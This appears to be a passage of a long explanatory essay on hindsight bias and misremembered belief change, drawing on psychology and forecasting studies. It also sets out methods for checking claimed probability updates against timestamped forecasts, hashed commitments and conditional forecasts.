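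Two statements by the same speaker can sometimes be checked against each other without any record of the speaker's earlier beliefs. Suppose a forecaster gives a claim a 10% chance, then raises it to 40% after seeing a certain result. Out of 100 such situations before the result, the claim is true in ten. If 40% is the right probability after the result, the claim is true in 40% of the situations that produce the result. Since the claim is true in only ten situations, the result can occur in at most 25. The forecaster must therefore have given the result a probability of 25% or less, so "I expected this result" and "It took me from 10% to 40%" cannot both be right. But if the forecaster remembers starting at 20%, the limit rises to 50%, and a result the forecaster had thought unlikely can seem to have had an even chance.

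Memory errors matter most when the original probability was very low. If a forecaster moves from 2% to 10%, the odds multiply by 5.4, but if the forecaster remembers starting at 1%, they seem to have multiplied by 11. Remembering 1% as 2% halves the ratio. Remembering 51% as 50% changes it by only about 4%. Rounding alone can distort the ratio near zero, because "about 1%" could mean anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, and the odds at the top of that range are three times those at the bottom. A large reported update from a tiny prior may therefore be due more to rounding than to the evidence.

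### Surprise in bits

The shrinkage formula doesn't apply to settled questions, because a probability of 100% has infinite log-odds and memory cannot cover a fraction of an infinite distance. A misremembered prior still distorts how surprised the forecaster should have been. One can measure surprise in bits as

surprise = −log₂(probability given to what happened).

A fair coin landing heads carries 1 bit of surprise, and an event that someone gave a 25% chance carries 2 bits. In Fischhoff and Beyth's example, a person gave an event a 30% chance but remembers giving it 50%. The event carried 1.74 bits of surprise at the original probability, but would have carried only 1 bit at the remembered one.

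That difference affects whether the event looks like a warning. If 30% was the right probability, the forecaster would get 1.74 bits of surprise 30% of the time and 0.51 bits the other 70%, an average of 0.88. The event was therefore about twice as surprising as the forecaster should have expected. A 50% forecast gives exactly 1 bit either way, so a forecaster who remembers 50% will think the event was no more surprising than expected. One event like this means little, since things with a 30% chance often happen. But forecasters who remember all their surprises this way will never notice that they have had too many.

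Yudkowsky makes the same point about theories, writing that the test of a model is how much probability it gave to what was observed. Suppose the forecaster's way of thinking gave 30% to each of five independent events, a rival's gave 50% to each, and all five happened. Each event favours the rival by 5 to 3, and all five together by (5/3)⁵, or about 13 to 1. If the forecaster remembers having said 50% each time, the two look equally good, and even a careful review of the whole series gives the forecaster no reason to prefer the rival.

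The study of investment bankers that Roese and Vohs cite applies similar reasoning to prices. In *Hindsight bias, risk perception and investment performance*, Biais and Weber (2008) model people with hindsight bias as forgetting how ignorant they were and so underestimating volatility, meaning how widely prices swing. For example, a trader who expected a price of 100, saw 110 and remembers having expected 104 thinks the forecast was off by 6 when it was off by 10. A trader who misremembers every forecast this way will underestimate how far prices tend to stray from expectations. In an experiment with 66 students, the published version found that hindsight bias did reduce estimates of volatility. That supports one part of the argument about learning from surprises, in a setting where a wrong estimate of uncertainty could cost money.

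### Does hindsight make people more confident later?

People who remember few surprises might become too confident about their next forecast. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research*, Fischhoff describes underestimating how much one has to learn as a form of overconfidence. A common example is a 1993 study by Dawson and colleagues, in which physicians with more experience of a heart procedure were more confident that they could estimate its results in advance, but no more accurate. The researchers suggested, but did not test, that these physicians had seen many results without first committing to an estimate, and had felt each time that they would have got it right.

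In the doctoral dissertation *Hindsight and Numeric Confidence*, Silverstein (2025) tested the general idea with 842 people online. They had five seconds to choose the larger of two expressions, such as "25% of 30" and "10% of 70". During training, one group answered without learning whether they were right, a second got feedback after each answer, and a third saw the correct answer already marked and said which one they would have chosen. Everyone then predicted their score on a 45-question test, took it without feedback and estimated how well they had done. A week later, 761 of them predicted their score on a similar, imaginary test.

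| Training | Right answers in training | Predicted test score | Estimated score after the test | Predicted score a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 75% | 56% | 56% | 56% |
| Feedback | 75% | 66% | 63% | 66% |
| Correct answer already marked | 86% (claimed) | 64% | 61% | 60% |

The people who saw the marked answers showed hindsight bias, since they claimed 11 points more than the others actually achieved. After training they were also more confident than the group without feedback, but this was because that group had lost confidence. Before training, participants expected to answer 64% of the training questions correctly. Confidence did not rise significantly in the other two groups. A week later, the four-point gap between the marked-answer and no-feedback groups was no longer statistically significant. A longer training session, with 25 questions instead of 8, did not make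 the marked-answer group more confident either.

All three groups scored about 75% on the test, so they had underrated themselves. The marked-answer group was more confident than the group without feedback, and its confidence was closer to its actual score. Silverstein suggests that hindsight might have had a larger effect on a task where people overrate themselves. In a second experiment, with 199 undergraduates, Silverstein compared marked answers with ordinary feedback and fitted a model to people's choices and response times. The estimates suggested that people trained with marked answers gathered evidence more slowly on the test and needed less of it before answering.

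Silverstein wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody had shown that hindsight bias raises confidence in later judgments. Some earlier experiments come close. He cites a 2011 study in which Chance and colleagues gave people the answers to a test while they took it and found them more confident about a second test without answers. In *Never underestimate your opponent* (2020), Danz let participants see some of their competitors' past performance and then choose between entering a tournament and earning a fixed rate for their work. Danz varied what participants knew in hindsight and concluded that hindsight bias leads people to overrate themselves relative to others and enter too many competitions. Presumably a rival's mistakes look worse to someone who has already seen the answers.

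These experiments concern confidence in one's ability at a short task, and the participants in Silverstein's marked-answer group had made no forecasts that they could misremember. We therefore can't tell from them whether forecasters who remember last year's events as less surprising than they were give overconfident probabilities for next year's. The arithmetic of surprise makes that link plausible, but Silverstein's results suggest that any effect on confidence may be small and short-lived.

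## Do people know how far they have changed their minds?

People often change their minds about open questions, as the people who misremembered their theories about flight MH370 did. Psychologists study these changes by asking people for their opinion, trying to change it, and then asking for both their current opinion and their original one.

### Remembering the new opinion as the old one

In 1973, Goethals and Reckman asked high-school students what they thought of bussing children between schools to achieve racial integration. The students then discussed it in small groups of people who shared their view, but each group also included someone working for the experimenters, who argued strongly for the other side. Most opinions shifted towards that person's position. The original opinions that students recalled afterwards were closer to their new opinions than to the ones they had first given.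 Wolfe and Williams (2018) describe this experiment in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change* and list others with similar results, on subjects such as politics and satisfaction with a dating partner. In one of them, a 1970 study by Bem and McConnell, students whose attitudes had shifted after they wrote an essay against their own view recalled having held the new attitude all along.

Wolfe and Williams tested whether people also misremember beliefs, meaning judgments about whether something is true, as opposed to feelings for or against it. At the start of a semester, they asked psychology students to rate their belief that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child, from 1 ("completely disbelieve") to 9 ("completely believe"). They invited only students who had answered 1 to 3 or 7 to 9, and 128 took part. Seven to eleven weeks later, each student read an article of about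 1,900 words that reviewed the research from one side, randomly assigned to either support or oppose the student's belief. Students then gave their current belief on one sheet, handed it in, and on a second sheet circled the number they thought they had chosen at the start of the semester.

In a second experiment, 117 students followed nearly the same procedure but read on paper and could take notes. The table gives the averages. Wolfe and Williams reversed the scale for believers, so 1 is the most extreme form of a student's original position and 5 means unsure.

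| Experiment | Article | Original belief | Recalled belief | Current belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Against the student's belief | 2.23 | 3.58 | 4.02 |
| 1 | For the student's belief | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| 2 | Against the student's belief | 2.18 | 3.48 | 3.92 |
| 2 | For the student's belief | 2.33 | 2.75 | 2.65 |

In the first experiment, students who read an opposing article moved about 1.8 points on average. Going by their own recollections, they had moved only 0.44 points, about a quarter of the actual change. The proportion was the same in the second experiment.

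That figure is probably too high, because Wolfe and Williams invited only students who had given a strong answer. Someone who would normally circle 3 or 4 may circle 2 on a particular day, so the invited students' later answers would tend to be milder even if nothing had persuaded them. This may be why students who read an article supporting their belief also became less extreme, and recalled having been less extreme. Subtracting their shifts from those of the other students leaves a change of about 1.4 points in belief and 0.9 in recollection, so recollection shifted 60% to 70% as much as belief. This correction is rough, because supportive articles may have had some effect of their own and neither experiment included students who read about something unrelated.

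Wolfe and Williams also report that opposing articles distorted memory only by changing beliefs. Students whose beliefs had changed more misremembered their original beliefs by more, and once the analysis accounted for this, the kind of article made no further difference. This fits the idea that people rebuild an old belief from their present one. But the analysis overstates the link between belief change and memory error, because Wolfe and Williams calculated both as differences from the same original answer. If a student's original answer was unusually extreme that day, both differences come out large.

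Understanding the article did not seem to help students remember their earlier beliefs. Those who recognized more of its sentences, or could list more of its evidence, recalled those beliefs no better. The students may never have had a firm belief to remember, since most had no children and knew little of the research. Wolfe and Williams suggest that some formed an opinion only when first asked. A forecaster who has thought about a question for years and published a number should have more to remember, but the experiments cannot show how much that helps.

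### Remembering a change that did not happen

People can also overestimate how much they have changed. In 1984, Conway and Ross studied students who took a course to improve their study skills. The course did not work, but afterwards the students recalled their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time. They could therefore believe they had improved without overrating their present skills. Graham and Coppock (discussed below) cite this as one of several studies in which people exaggerated how much they had improved.

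Michael Ross, one of the two researchers, proposed a theory in 1989 that covers both errors. As Wolfe and Williams explain it, people who try to recall an old attitude start from their present one, then judge whether they are likely to have changed, using general beliefs about how stable such things are. Someone who assumes that opinions on racial integration are stable will conclude that their old opinion was much like their present one. Someone who has just finished a course meant to improve study skills will assume that their skills have changed and conclude that they used to be worse. Either assumption may be wrong in a particular case, even if it is reasonable in general.

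If a forecaster has gone from 20% to 40%, the theory predicts that how they misremember the 20% depends on what they believe about themselves. A forecaster who thinks "I've held roughly this view for years" might remember 35%, while one who thinks "I used to be a real sceptic" might remember 5%. Hindsight bias alone cannot explain the second error, which would exaggerate the update.

The theory's flexibility is also a weakness. Unless researchers find out what people assume about their own stability before asking them to remember, they can explain any error by supposing that people held the assumption that would produce it. Wolfe and Williams did not ask their students whether they thought their beliefs about spanking were stable. They offer a second explanation, that a present belief comes to mind more easily than an old one, and say that both explanations could apply. They also report that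 varying the order of the two questions in a later study made no difference, which counts against the possibility that students recalled something close to their current belief because they had just written it down.

### Why "Did this change your mind?" is a bad question

These experiments all asked people for their old opinion, and the researchers then worked out the change. Pollsters and interviewers usually ask about the change itself. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, found nearly 200 such questions in American polls from 2017 and 2018. After several women accused the Senate candidate Roy Moore of sexual misconduct, 29% of the 575 Alabama voters in one poll said the allegations made them more likely to support him.

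Commentators were appalled, but Graham and Coppock think many of these voters meant that they supported Moore anyway. They call this response substitution, which happens when people answer a question by expressing something they want to say rather than what they were asked. For example, a diner who liked the service but hated the food may rate the service "terrible". On this account, a voter who hears "Did this make you more or less likely to support him?" instead answers the question "Do you support him?"

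Graham and Coppock tested this by letting half of those who answered a question about change first say how strongly they supported the politician or policy. That half was about 10 percentage points less likely to report any change. The reduction was larger among Democrats and Republicans than among independents, who presumably had less allegiance to express. Stating a position first did not remove the bias, though.

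Graham and Coppock therefore proposed a different method, which they call the counterfactual format. It asks people for their present attitude, then asks them to imagine not knowing a certain piece of information and say what their attitude would have been. The researcher subtracts one answer from the other. People can fail to disregard the information, just as Fischhoff's students often failed to set aside an ending they had read. Graham and Coppock therefore treat the result as a measure of the effect people believe the information had, which may differ from its real effect.

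To measure the real effect, the researchers ran experiments in which they randomly assigned people to read a short account of a politician or policy with or without the information. Because assignment was random, the difference between the groups' average attitudes is an unbiased estimate of the effect. One account described Tony Cornish, a little-known Republican state legislator in Minnesota whom a Democratic colleague had accused of sexual harassment. The scores in the last two columns are on a seven-point scale of support.

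| Respondents | Answers when asked how the accusation changed their support | Change according to the counterfactual format | Change according to the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 87% less likely, 2% more likely | −0.49 | +0.02 |
| Republicans | 24% less likely, 19% more likely | −1.07 | −2.01 |

In the experiment, the accusation greatly reduced Cornish's support among Republicans and barely reduced it among Democrats, but answers to the direct question suggested the reverse. Few Democrats would have voted for him anyway, so he had little support to lose, but they said "less likely" because they disapproved of him. In the counterfactual format, people got the overall pattern right, but Democrats' answers implied a loss that had not occurred, and Republicans' answers implied only about half of the actual loss. Only about 50 Democrats and 40 Republicans answered the direct question,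 but the errors are too large to be explained by the small samples.

Graham and Coppock tested ten pieces of information in this way, separately for Democrats and Republicans, which gave 20 comparisons. The direct question gave the wrong direction for the effect in 12 of them, and the counterfactual format in 3. Random guessing would be wrong in about 10. Some of the real effects were so close to zero that their direction hardly matters, so the size of the errors is more informative. For example, 70% of Republicans said that a list of provisions in the 2017 tax law made them more supportive of it, and none said it made them less supportive, but the experiment found only a small effect that was not statistically significant.

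The counterfactual format got the direction of the effect wrong in three cases. The paper says that in all three, neither the format's estimate nor the experiment's could be distinguished from zero, but according to its *Errata* this is true of only two. The exception is the Democrats' verdict on Cornish, where the counterfactual format showed an effect that the experiment did not find. The counterfactual estimate differed significantly from the experimental one in 6 of the 20 comparisons. So the counterfactual format is much better than asking about change directly, but it still measures people's opinions about themselves.

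In *Are Trump's Indictments Rallying His Base?* (2023), Barari, Coppock and colleagues compared the two methods on a real event, Donald Trump's federal indictment for allegedly mishandling classified documents. The direct question again produced overwhelmingly partisan answers and implausibly large effects. The researchers had no experiment to check these results against, because nearly everyone had already heard the news.

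Response substitution may also explain an older finding about people who read arguments on both sides of a controversial issue. When asked whether their opinion has changed, they tend to say it has become stronger, but ratings from before and after the reading generally do not show this. Wolfe and Williams suggest that these readers remember their earlier attitudes poorly. But a memory drawn towards the present attitude would make them report too little change, and they report too much. Readers who use the question to restate their side would say their opinion had become stronger even if it had not.

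### What "without this evidence" means

The counterfactual question and the question about an earlier forecast can have different correct answers. Suppose that, the day before a company announces the results of a trial, a forecaster thinks the trial has an 80% chance of success. The forecaster would give a claim a 40% chance if the trial succeeded and 30% if it failed, and so gives it 38% that day (0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 30). The trial succeeds, and the forecaster moves to 40%.

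The forecaster's recorded update is 2 points, from 38% to 40%. Had the trial failed, the forecaster would now put the claim at 30%, a difference of 10 points. Most of the effect was already in the forecast because success was expected. The 2 points measure what the forecaster learned on the day, while the 10 points measure the difference between the two possible results. If asked to answer without knowing that the trial had taken place, the forecaster might say 38%, or a lower number if they imagine never having heard of the trial at all. An interviewer who wants to compare someone's answer with a dated forecast therefore has to ask for the probability on a particular day, and accept that people may remember it poorly.

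### Memories of the pandemic

Opinions about COVID-19 are a good test of recall because researchers surveyed people repeatedly during the pandemic and could later ask the same people to recall their earlier answers. Sprengholz, Henkel and colleagues (2023) did this in *Historical Narratives about the COVID-19 Pandemic are Motivationally Biased*, a preprint that *Nature* published two months later.

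In their first study, the researchers resurveyed 1,644 German adults in late 2022 who had answered a survey in 2020 or early 2021. The participants gave their present views on matters such as the risk of infection and their trust in science, and tried to recall their earlier answers. To help them, the researchers described the situation at the time and showed them a graph of case numbers. On most questions, people's recollections still depended heavily on their present views.

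The direction of the error depended on whether people had been vaccinated. Vaccinated people had originally rated their probability of infection at an average of 3.68 on a seven-point scale, but recalled an average of 4.30. The more strongly they identified with being vaccinated (agreeing, for example, that they were proud of it), the more they overstated their earlier concern. Unvaccinated people who identified strongly with their choice recalled having thought infection less likely than they had. In both cases, the errors made people's earlier views fit their later decision better. Because these errors run in opposite directions, they partly cancel out in a mixed sample, so a small average error need not mean that people remember well.

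Sprengholz and colleagues then tried to make people's recall more accurate. In a second study, with 3,105 Germans and Austrians, some people learned how often others had misremembered their answers, and some could improve their chances in a lottery for €100 by recalling accurately. Neither measure made a significant difference. In a third study, 906 vaccinated Germans tried to recall answers from about two years earlier, and half of them could win €25 each, with a better chance the closer they came to their original answer. This helped a little, reducing the overstatement of infection risk by about a quarter and bringing recollections somewhat closer to the original answers.

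The researchers take this as evidence of motivated distortion, meaning that people misremember partly because they want to have held certain views. In support, they report that the money had no significant effect when people were asked what time of day they had taken the earlier survey, which nobody has a motive to misremember. But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because the money raised the weight of the original answer by about as much for the time of day (0.09) as for the questions about the pandemic (0.08). The increase for the time of day was probably not significant (p = 0.076) only because it rests on one answer from each person, rather than six. Perhaps people who stand to win money just try harder to remember. The link with identity is better evidence of a motive, but it is a correlation, and the researchers say they cannot tell whether identity shapes memory or memory shapes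 identity.

### Reasons to seem consistent or open-minded

A forecaster who has argued for years that a risk is serious or overblown may want to seem consistent, and is then likely to report too small an update. The students who discussed bussing or read about spanking made this error with little apparent reason to care about consistency, so it does not require a motive. The pandemic study suggests that a motive makes the error larger, because people with a stronger stake in their choice misremembered more. This is less certain, since nobody in the study had to defend a record in public.

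Another forecaster may report too large an update to seem open-minded. The students on the study-skills course are the closest comparison, but they believed they had changed for a different reason: they had spent time trying to improve. None of these studies tested people who gain approval by changing their opinions. If Ross is right, exaggeration would depend on whether forecasters believe that they revise their views a great deal. The usual tendency to remember past views as closer to present ones would still work against it, and it is hard to predict which effect would be stronger.

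How the forecaster describes the change may matter as much as the motive. "I went from 10% to 40%" contains a recalled number, and in most of the experiments such recollections drift towards the present view. "This was a huge update for me" contains no earlier number, and may express how strongly the speaker now holds the view or how important they think the news is. Graham and Coppock found that answers of this second kind exaggerate change, but they studied anonymous survey respondents and political opinions. If forecasters are like these respondents, the same person will tend to understate a change when recalling numbers and overstate it when describing its size in words.

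## How can timestamped forecasts check a claimed update?

Timestamped forecasts can show how far someone really moved, as long as whoever checks them makes a few choices before looking at the numbers.

### Checking a claim step by step

1. Fix the question. Write down what has to happen, by when, and who decides whether it has happened. "The airline will go bankrupt" could mean that it files for court protection or that it stops flying.
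2. Find the last forecast the person made on that question before the evidence arrived, and the first one after it.
3. Convert both to odds and divide the later odds by the earlier ones. Do the same with the two numbers in the claim, and compare.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for periods of similar length without notable news, to see how much the person's forecasts move anyway.

Suppose an airline publishes bad quarterly results on 10 May. On 20 May a journalist writes that the results "took me from 15% to 40%" on whether the airline will file for court protection this year. The journalist also uses a forecasting site, which has stored their forecasts on the same question.

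| Date | Forecast | Odds | Odds divided by previous odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 April | 22% | 0.28 | |
| 20 April | 28% | 0.39 | 1.4 |
| 2 May | 25% | 0.33 | 0.9 |
| 11 May | 38% | 0.61 | 1.8 |

The journalist claims an update that raised the odds by a factor of 3.8, but in the recorded forecasts the odds rose by a factor of 1.8. The claimed posterior is nearly right (40%, against 38% in the record), so most of the discrepancy comes from the prior, which the journalist gave as 15% when it was 25%. Hindsight bias would have pulled the remembered prior up towards 38%, so it cannot explain this error. Perhaps the journalist remembers a lower prior because they think of themselves as someone who used to trust the airline.

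In the two quiet periods, the odds were multiplied by 1.4 and then by 0.9. Some of the 1.8 may therefore be ordinary wavering, though two periods are too few to show how much. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in an experiment and in betting and financial markets that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. If the journalist does the same, the odds moved too much in the quiet periods and too little in the week of the results, so the comparison will make the results look less important than they were.

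The checker should choose the dates before seeing the forecasts, because otherwise they could pick dates that make the claim look better or worse. Starting from 20 April instead of 2 May would give a factor of 1.6, and starting from 12 April would give 2.2. If rumours about the results circulated in early May, the checker should start from the last forecast before the rumours, but the evidence that they circulated should come from news coverage, not from the forecasts.

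A claimed update can differ from the recorded forecasts even if no one misremembered. The journalist may have been describing how strongly the results suggested that the airline was in trouble, rather than how likely it was to file this year. In the experiments in *The Inference‐Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (2026), participants reacted too little to a signal when judging the underlying state of affairs, but too much to the same signal when revising a forecast of a future outcome. An honest person could therefore give two different accounts of how much one piece of news changed their beliefs.

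### The recall test

If the journalist had looked up the old forecasts before writing, the claim would have been correct, but it would not have been evidence of what the journalist remembered. To test memory, someone has to ask for the remembered prior before anyone opens the record.

The checker should ask about a specific date, for example, "What probability did you give on 2 May that the airline would file for court protection this year?" The person should also say whether they remember the number or are working it out, and whether they have looked at their old forecasts since. They should then give their current forecast before the checker opens the record. The checker should give no warning of the test, as in the Nixon study, because people who expect it can memorize their numbers.

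If the journalist remembers a prior of 33%, but recorded 25% and now forecasts 38%, then the remembered prior has moved about two-thirds of the way towards the current forecast in log-odds. One such error could easily be chance. Suppose the checker asks about 20 forecasts that have since changed, and 15 of the remembered priors are wrong in the direction of the current forecast. If errors were equally likely in both directions, at least 15 would go that way only about one time in fifty. The 20 forecasts need to be about different things, because a single piece of news could distort the memory of every forecast it affected.

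The checker should also ask about some questions on which the person's view has hardly changed, to see how much of the error is ordinary forgetting.

Warning forecasters about hindsight bias is unlikely to work as well as checking their timestamped forecasts. Yudkowsky describes an experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), based on a court case about a flood, in which people judged whether a city should have taken precautions. Of those who knew only what the city had known, 24% thought it should have. Of those who also knew that the flood had happened, 57% found the city negligent. In a third group, who knew about the flood and were told to avoid hindsight bias, 56% did.

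### What different records prove

Forecasting platforms provide the most convenient records. Metaculus, for example, says it poses questions about future events to a community of forecasters and keeps score for thousands of them. Other kinds of records can also be used, but each leaves some uncertainty.

| Record | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast on a platform | The number a person entered at a given time, on a question with written rules | Whether the person still believed it weeks later |
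| Market price | The price at which two people traded | What either of them thought the probability was |
| A person's own bet | That the price looked good to them | How good it looked |
| Dated post | What the author was willing to state publicly | Whether the author has edited it, or deleted others |
| Archived copy of a page | The wording on the day an outside service copied it | The wording on other days |
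| Published hash | That a private text existed by a certain date | How many other texts the author prepared |

A bet gives only a limit on someone's probability. Suppose a contract pays £1 if the airline files for court protection. Someone who buys it for 30p presumably thinks the chance is above 30%, but their estimate could be 35% or 80%. Even that limit doesn't hold if the buyer is hedging. A caterer the airline owes money to might think the chance is 20% and still pay 30p as insurance.

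People who can't publish their forecasts at the time, such as analysts who work with confidential information, can publish a cryptographic hash instead. A cryptographic hash function turns any text into a short string of characters, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. If an analyst publishes the hash of a forecast and releases the text a year later, anyone can run the text through the function and confirm that the result matches the published hash.

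If a hashed forecast is just a sentence with a whole-number percentage in it, a reader who knows the sentence can hash all 101 versions and see which one matches. The analyst should therefore add a long random string to the text before hashing it. A dishonest analyst could also publish 101 hashes, one for each percentage, and later release only the text that turned out well. To guard against this, analysts can publish all their hashes in a single numbered list and promise to release every text by a fixed date. Readers can then count any missing text against the analyst.

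### Committing to an update in advance

A forecaster can also record an update before the evidence arrives, by making forecasts that are conditional on the result. On 2 May, the journalist could have written down three numbers: a 30% chance that the airline would report a loss of more than £200 million, a 46% chance of a court filing if it did, and a 16% chance if it did not. Together they imply an overall forecast of

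0.30 × 46% + 0.70 × 16% = 25%.

Each conditional forecast commits the journalist to an update. A loss of more than £200 million should raise the odds from 0.33 to 0.85, a factor of about 2.6, and a smaller loss should cut them to 0.19, a factor of about 0.6. Suppose the loss exceeds £200 million, but the journalist moves to only 38%, or odds of about 0.61. Either the journalist has reacted less than planned, or the results contained something that the three numbers did not cover, such as a new bank loan. To argue for the second explanation, the journalist has to identify the additional information.

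Recording in advance what people would forecast after either result also exposes those who would treat any result as support for their view. A current forecast should be a weighted average of the two conditional forecasts, so it has to lie between them. A forecaster who is at 25% but would go to 30% after a large loss and 35% after a small one should already be between 30% and 35%.

The gap between 46% and 16% also gives the counterfactual that interviewers seek when they ask people to imagine not knowing something. The journalist didn't have to imagine this, having written the numbers before knowing the results. However, the journalist had to foresee which feature of the results would matter, so conditional forecasts work badly for surprises. They work best for events with a few clearly defined outcomes, such as votes, verdicts and trials with a stated measure of success.

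### Does the forecaster move too much?

Someone's forecast record can match their claims even if their beliefs swing for no good reason. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) describes a test for such swings that doesn't require knowing what the evidence was or how strong it should have been.

Movement in a series of forecasts can be measured by adding up the squares of the changes. Uncertainty can be measured by p(1 − p), where p is the forecast as a fraction. It is 0.25 at a forecast of 50%, 0.16 at 20% or 80%, and zero at 0% or 100%. For a coherent forecaster, meaning one who updates by multiplying prior odds by the likelihood ratio, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, so people whose forecasts move a lot should, on average, become much less uncertain.

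The proof takes two steps. Let p be today's forecast and q the next one. Multiplying out the brackets gives

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

The left side is the movement minus the fall in uncertainty. On the right side, p is already known, so only q is uncertain. A coherent forecaster's expected next forecast equals the present one, because anyone who expected to be at 40% tomorrow would have a reason to be at 40% today. So p − q averages zero, and so does the whole right side. The same holds for every later step, so the sum over all steps also averages zero.

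If a question eventually settles, uncertainty ends at zero, so the expected total movement equals the uncertainty at the start. For example, a forecast that two fair coins will both land heads starts at 25%, with an uncertainty of 3/16. Half the time, the first coin lands tails, the forecast drops to 0%, and the movement is 1/16. Otherwise, the forecast rises to 50%, then goes to 100% or 0%, and the total movement is 5/16. The expected movement is the average of 1/16 and 5/16, which is 3/16.

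Now suppose a forecaster gives the series 20%, 35%, 25%, 50%, 45% on a question that is still open.

| Change | Movement | Fall in uncertainty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 35% | 0.0225 | −0.0675 | 0.0900 |
| 35% to 25% | 0.0100 | 0.0400 | −0.0300 |
| 25% to 50% | 0.0625 | −0.0625 | 0.1250 |
| 50% to 45% | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0 |
| Total | 0.0975 | −0.0875 | 0.1850 |

The forecaster has moved by 0.0975, and their uncertainty has risen by 0.0875. This proves very little, even though it looks bad, because the rule is about averages. A coherent forecaster who starts at 20% can reach 45% up to 44 times in 100, by the same calculation that gave a limit of 25 times in 100 for a move from 10% to 40%.

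Augenblick and Rabin give a limit for a single series. If a forecast starts at 20% and continues until the question settles, their formula implies that a coherent forecaster's movement will exceed about 2.2 no more than 5% of the time. The movement in the series above is less than a twentieth of that limit. The limit is deliberately cautious, but this forecaster would also pass a much tighter one.

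A single series of forecasts can't show that someone moves too little. Suppose a politician will win an election unless they make a gaffe in the next 100 days, and they have an even chance of making none. If no gaffe comes, a coherent forecast rises from 50% to 100% in 100 small steps, and the total movement, measured as the sum of squared changes, is only about 0.003. The other half of the time, a gaffe sends the forecast to zero in one jump. Forecasters who edge in one direction week after week therefore need not be biased, because they may be tracking a danger that keeps not happening.

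The test becomes useful when it combines many series. Augenblick and Rabin suggest a total movement of at least 3 as a rule of thumb, which would take about 31 series like the one above. But in their simulations of forecasters who gave each new signal somewhat too much weight, the test caught the error only 10% of the time with 10 series, 23% with 30 and 62% with 100. It also ignores every step that starts at exactly 50%, so a person who always jumped from 50% to 75% whatever the news would pass, as the last row of the table illustrates.

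On the standard view, a rational person cannot predict the direction of their own next update. The philosopher Kevin Dorst has argued that it can be rational to do so, and uses the idea to explain political polarization. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a post on LessWrong, defends the standard view. For published forecasts, the standard view also has a practical argument in its favour. Someone who says 25% today and expects to say 40% next week would be willing to sell a bet that pays £1 for 25p now and expect to buy it back for 40p, at a loss. Whatever one thinks about rational belief in general, a reader who wants the forecaster's best estimate would rather have the 40%.

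### How real forecasts move

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to forecasts that volunteers had made about world events between 2011 and 2014. According to a 2019 manuscript of their paper, 3,408 forecasters made 593,218 forecasts on 291 events, and the movement in their forecasts was 20% greater than the fall in uncertainty.

Careless entry of numbers seems unlikely to explain the excess movement. To produce that much by accident, someone who believed 50% would have to enter anything from about 25% to 75%. Rounding might explain a little of it. In one simulation, rounding to the nearest 5% made almost no difference, but rounding to the nearest 10% added about 9%. Moving too much also looks like a habit. Among forecasters who made more forecasts than average, excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half.

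Excess movement means that forecasts tend to drift back towards 50%. A forecaster at 80%, for example, will on average give a slightly lower number next time. So when a forecaster with this tendency truthfully reports moving from 50% to 80%, a listener should expect part of the move to reverse.

Two other sources of forecasts came closer to the benchmark. On the betting exchange Betfair, prices for nearly 300,000 sporting events moved 4.6% too much, or 1.2% once the researchers removed very small trades. A baseball website's algorithm, which estimates each team's chance of winning after every play, moved 7% too little. People reporting their own prospects did far worse. In a nationally representative survey of wage expectations (Brown and Chan 2025, *How Much Can I Make*), movement was 518% of the fall in uncertainty, and simulations suggested that measurement error alone was unlikely to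 produce that. Tournament volunteers are probably a better guide than survey respondents to people who publish probabilities, but the range shows that one group's benchmark may not fit another.

### Small, frequent revisions

Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied whether the way people revise their forecasts is a sign of skill. Their data came from 515 people who forecast on 481 questions in a four-year tournament run by the American intelligence community's research agency. Questions typically stayed open for about three months. The average forecaster made only two forecasts per question and changed their estimate by 20 percentage points at a time.

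The researchers scored accuracy with the Brier score, calculated here as twice the square of the gap between 100% and the probability a person gave to what happened. Zero is perfect, and always saying 50% earns 0.5. They measured each person's updating habits on a random half of that person's questions and accuracy on the other half. A forecaster who moved 10 percentage points at a time had a predicted score of 0.33, compared with 0.39 for one who moved 31 points. Revising more often predicted a similar advantage.

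Small revisions and frequent revisions seem to help for different reasons. People who made small revisions had better first forecasts, so they had less to correct. Frequent revisers started no better than others but improved over time. The tournament's most successful forecasters, whom the organisers named superforecasters, later made about five forecasts per question and revised by 11 points at a time, although by then they were working in teams.

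Making people's updates smaller can make their forecasts less accurate. Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's forecasts with each revision made 30% smaller, and the final forecasts got worse, by up to 4%. Making revisions 20% to 30% larger improved them by 0.3%, so the forecasters had, if anything, reacted slightly too little. But when Atanasov and colleagues applied Augenblick and Rabin's test, they found too much movement on average, with only the people who took small steps close to the benchmark. Both results can hold if people waver too much along the way but still end up too cautious. The finding of too much movement agrees with Augenblick and Rabin's own result but doesn't independently confirm it, because both papers use data from the same tournament.

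Large, infrequent revisions were associated with poor accuracy in this tournament, but a particular large revision may still be justified. Atanasov and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to fields where information arrives in a few big pieces, such as drug trials. The release of a new AI model may be more like a drug trial than like diplomatic news, which arrives gradually.

### When the number is not what the person believed

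A stored forecast may be out of date, though the discussion so far has treated it as what the person believed on the day before the evidence. Baley and Turén (2024), in *Lumpy Forecasts*, found that even professional inflation forecasters revise rarely but by large amounts. Their model explains this partly by a fixed cost of revising, so a forecaster whose opinion has shifted a little will not change the old number.

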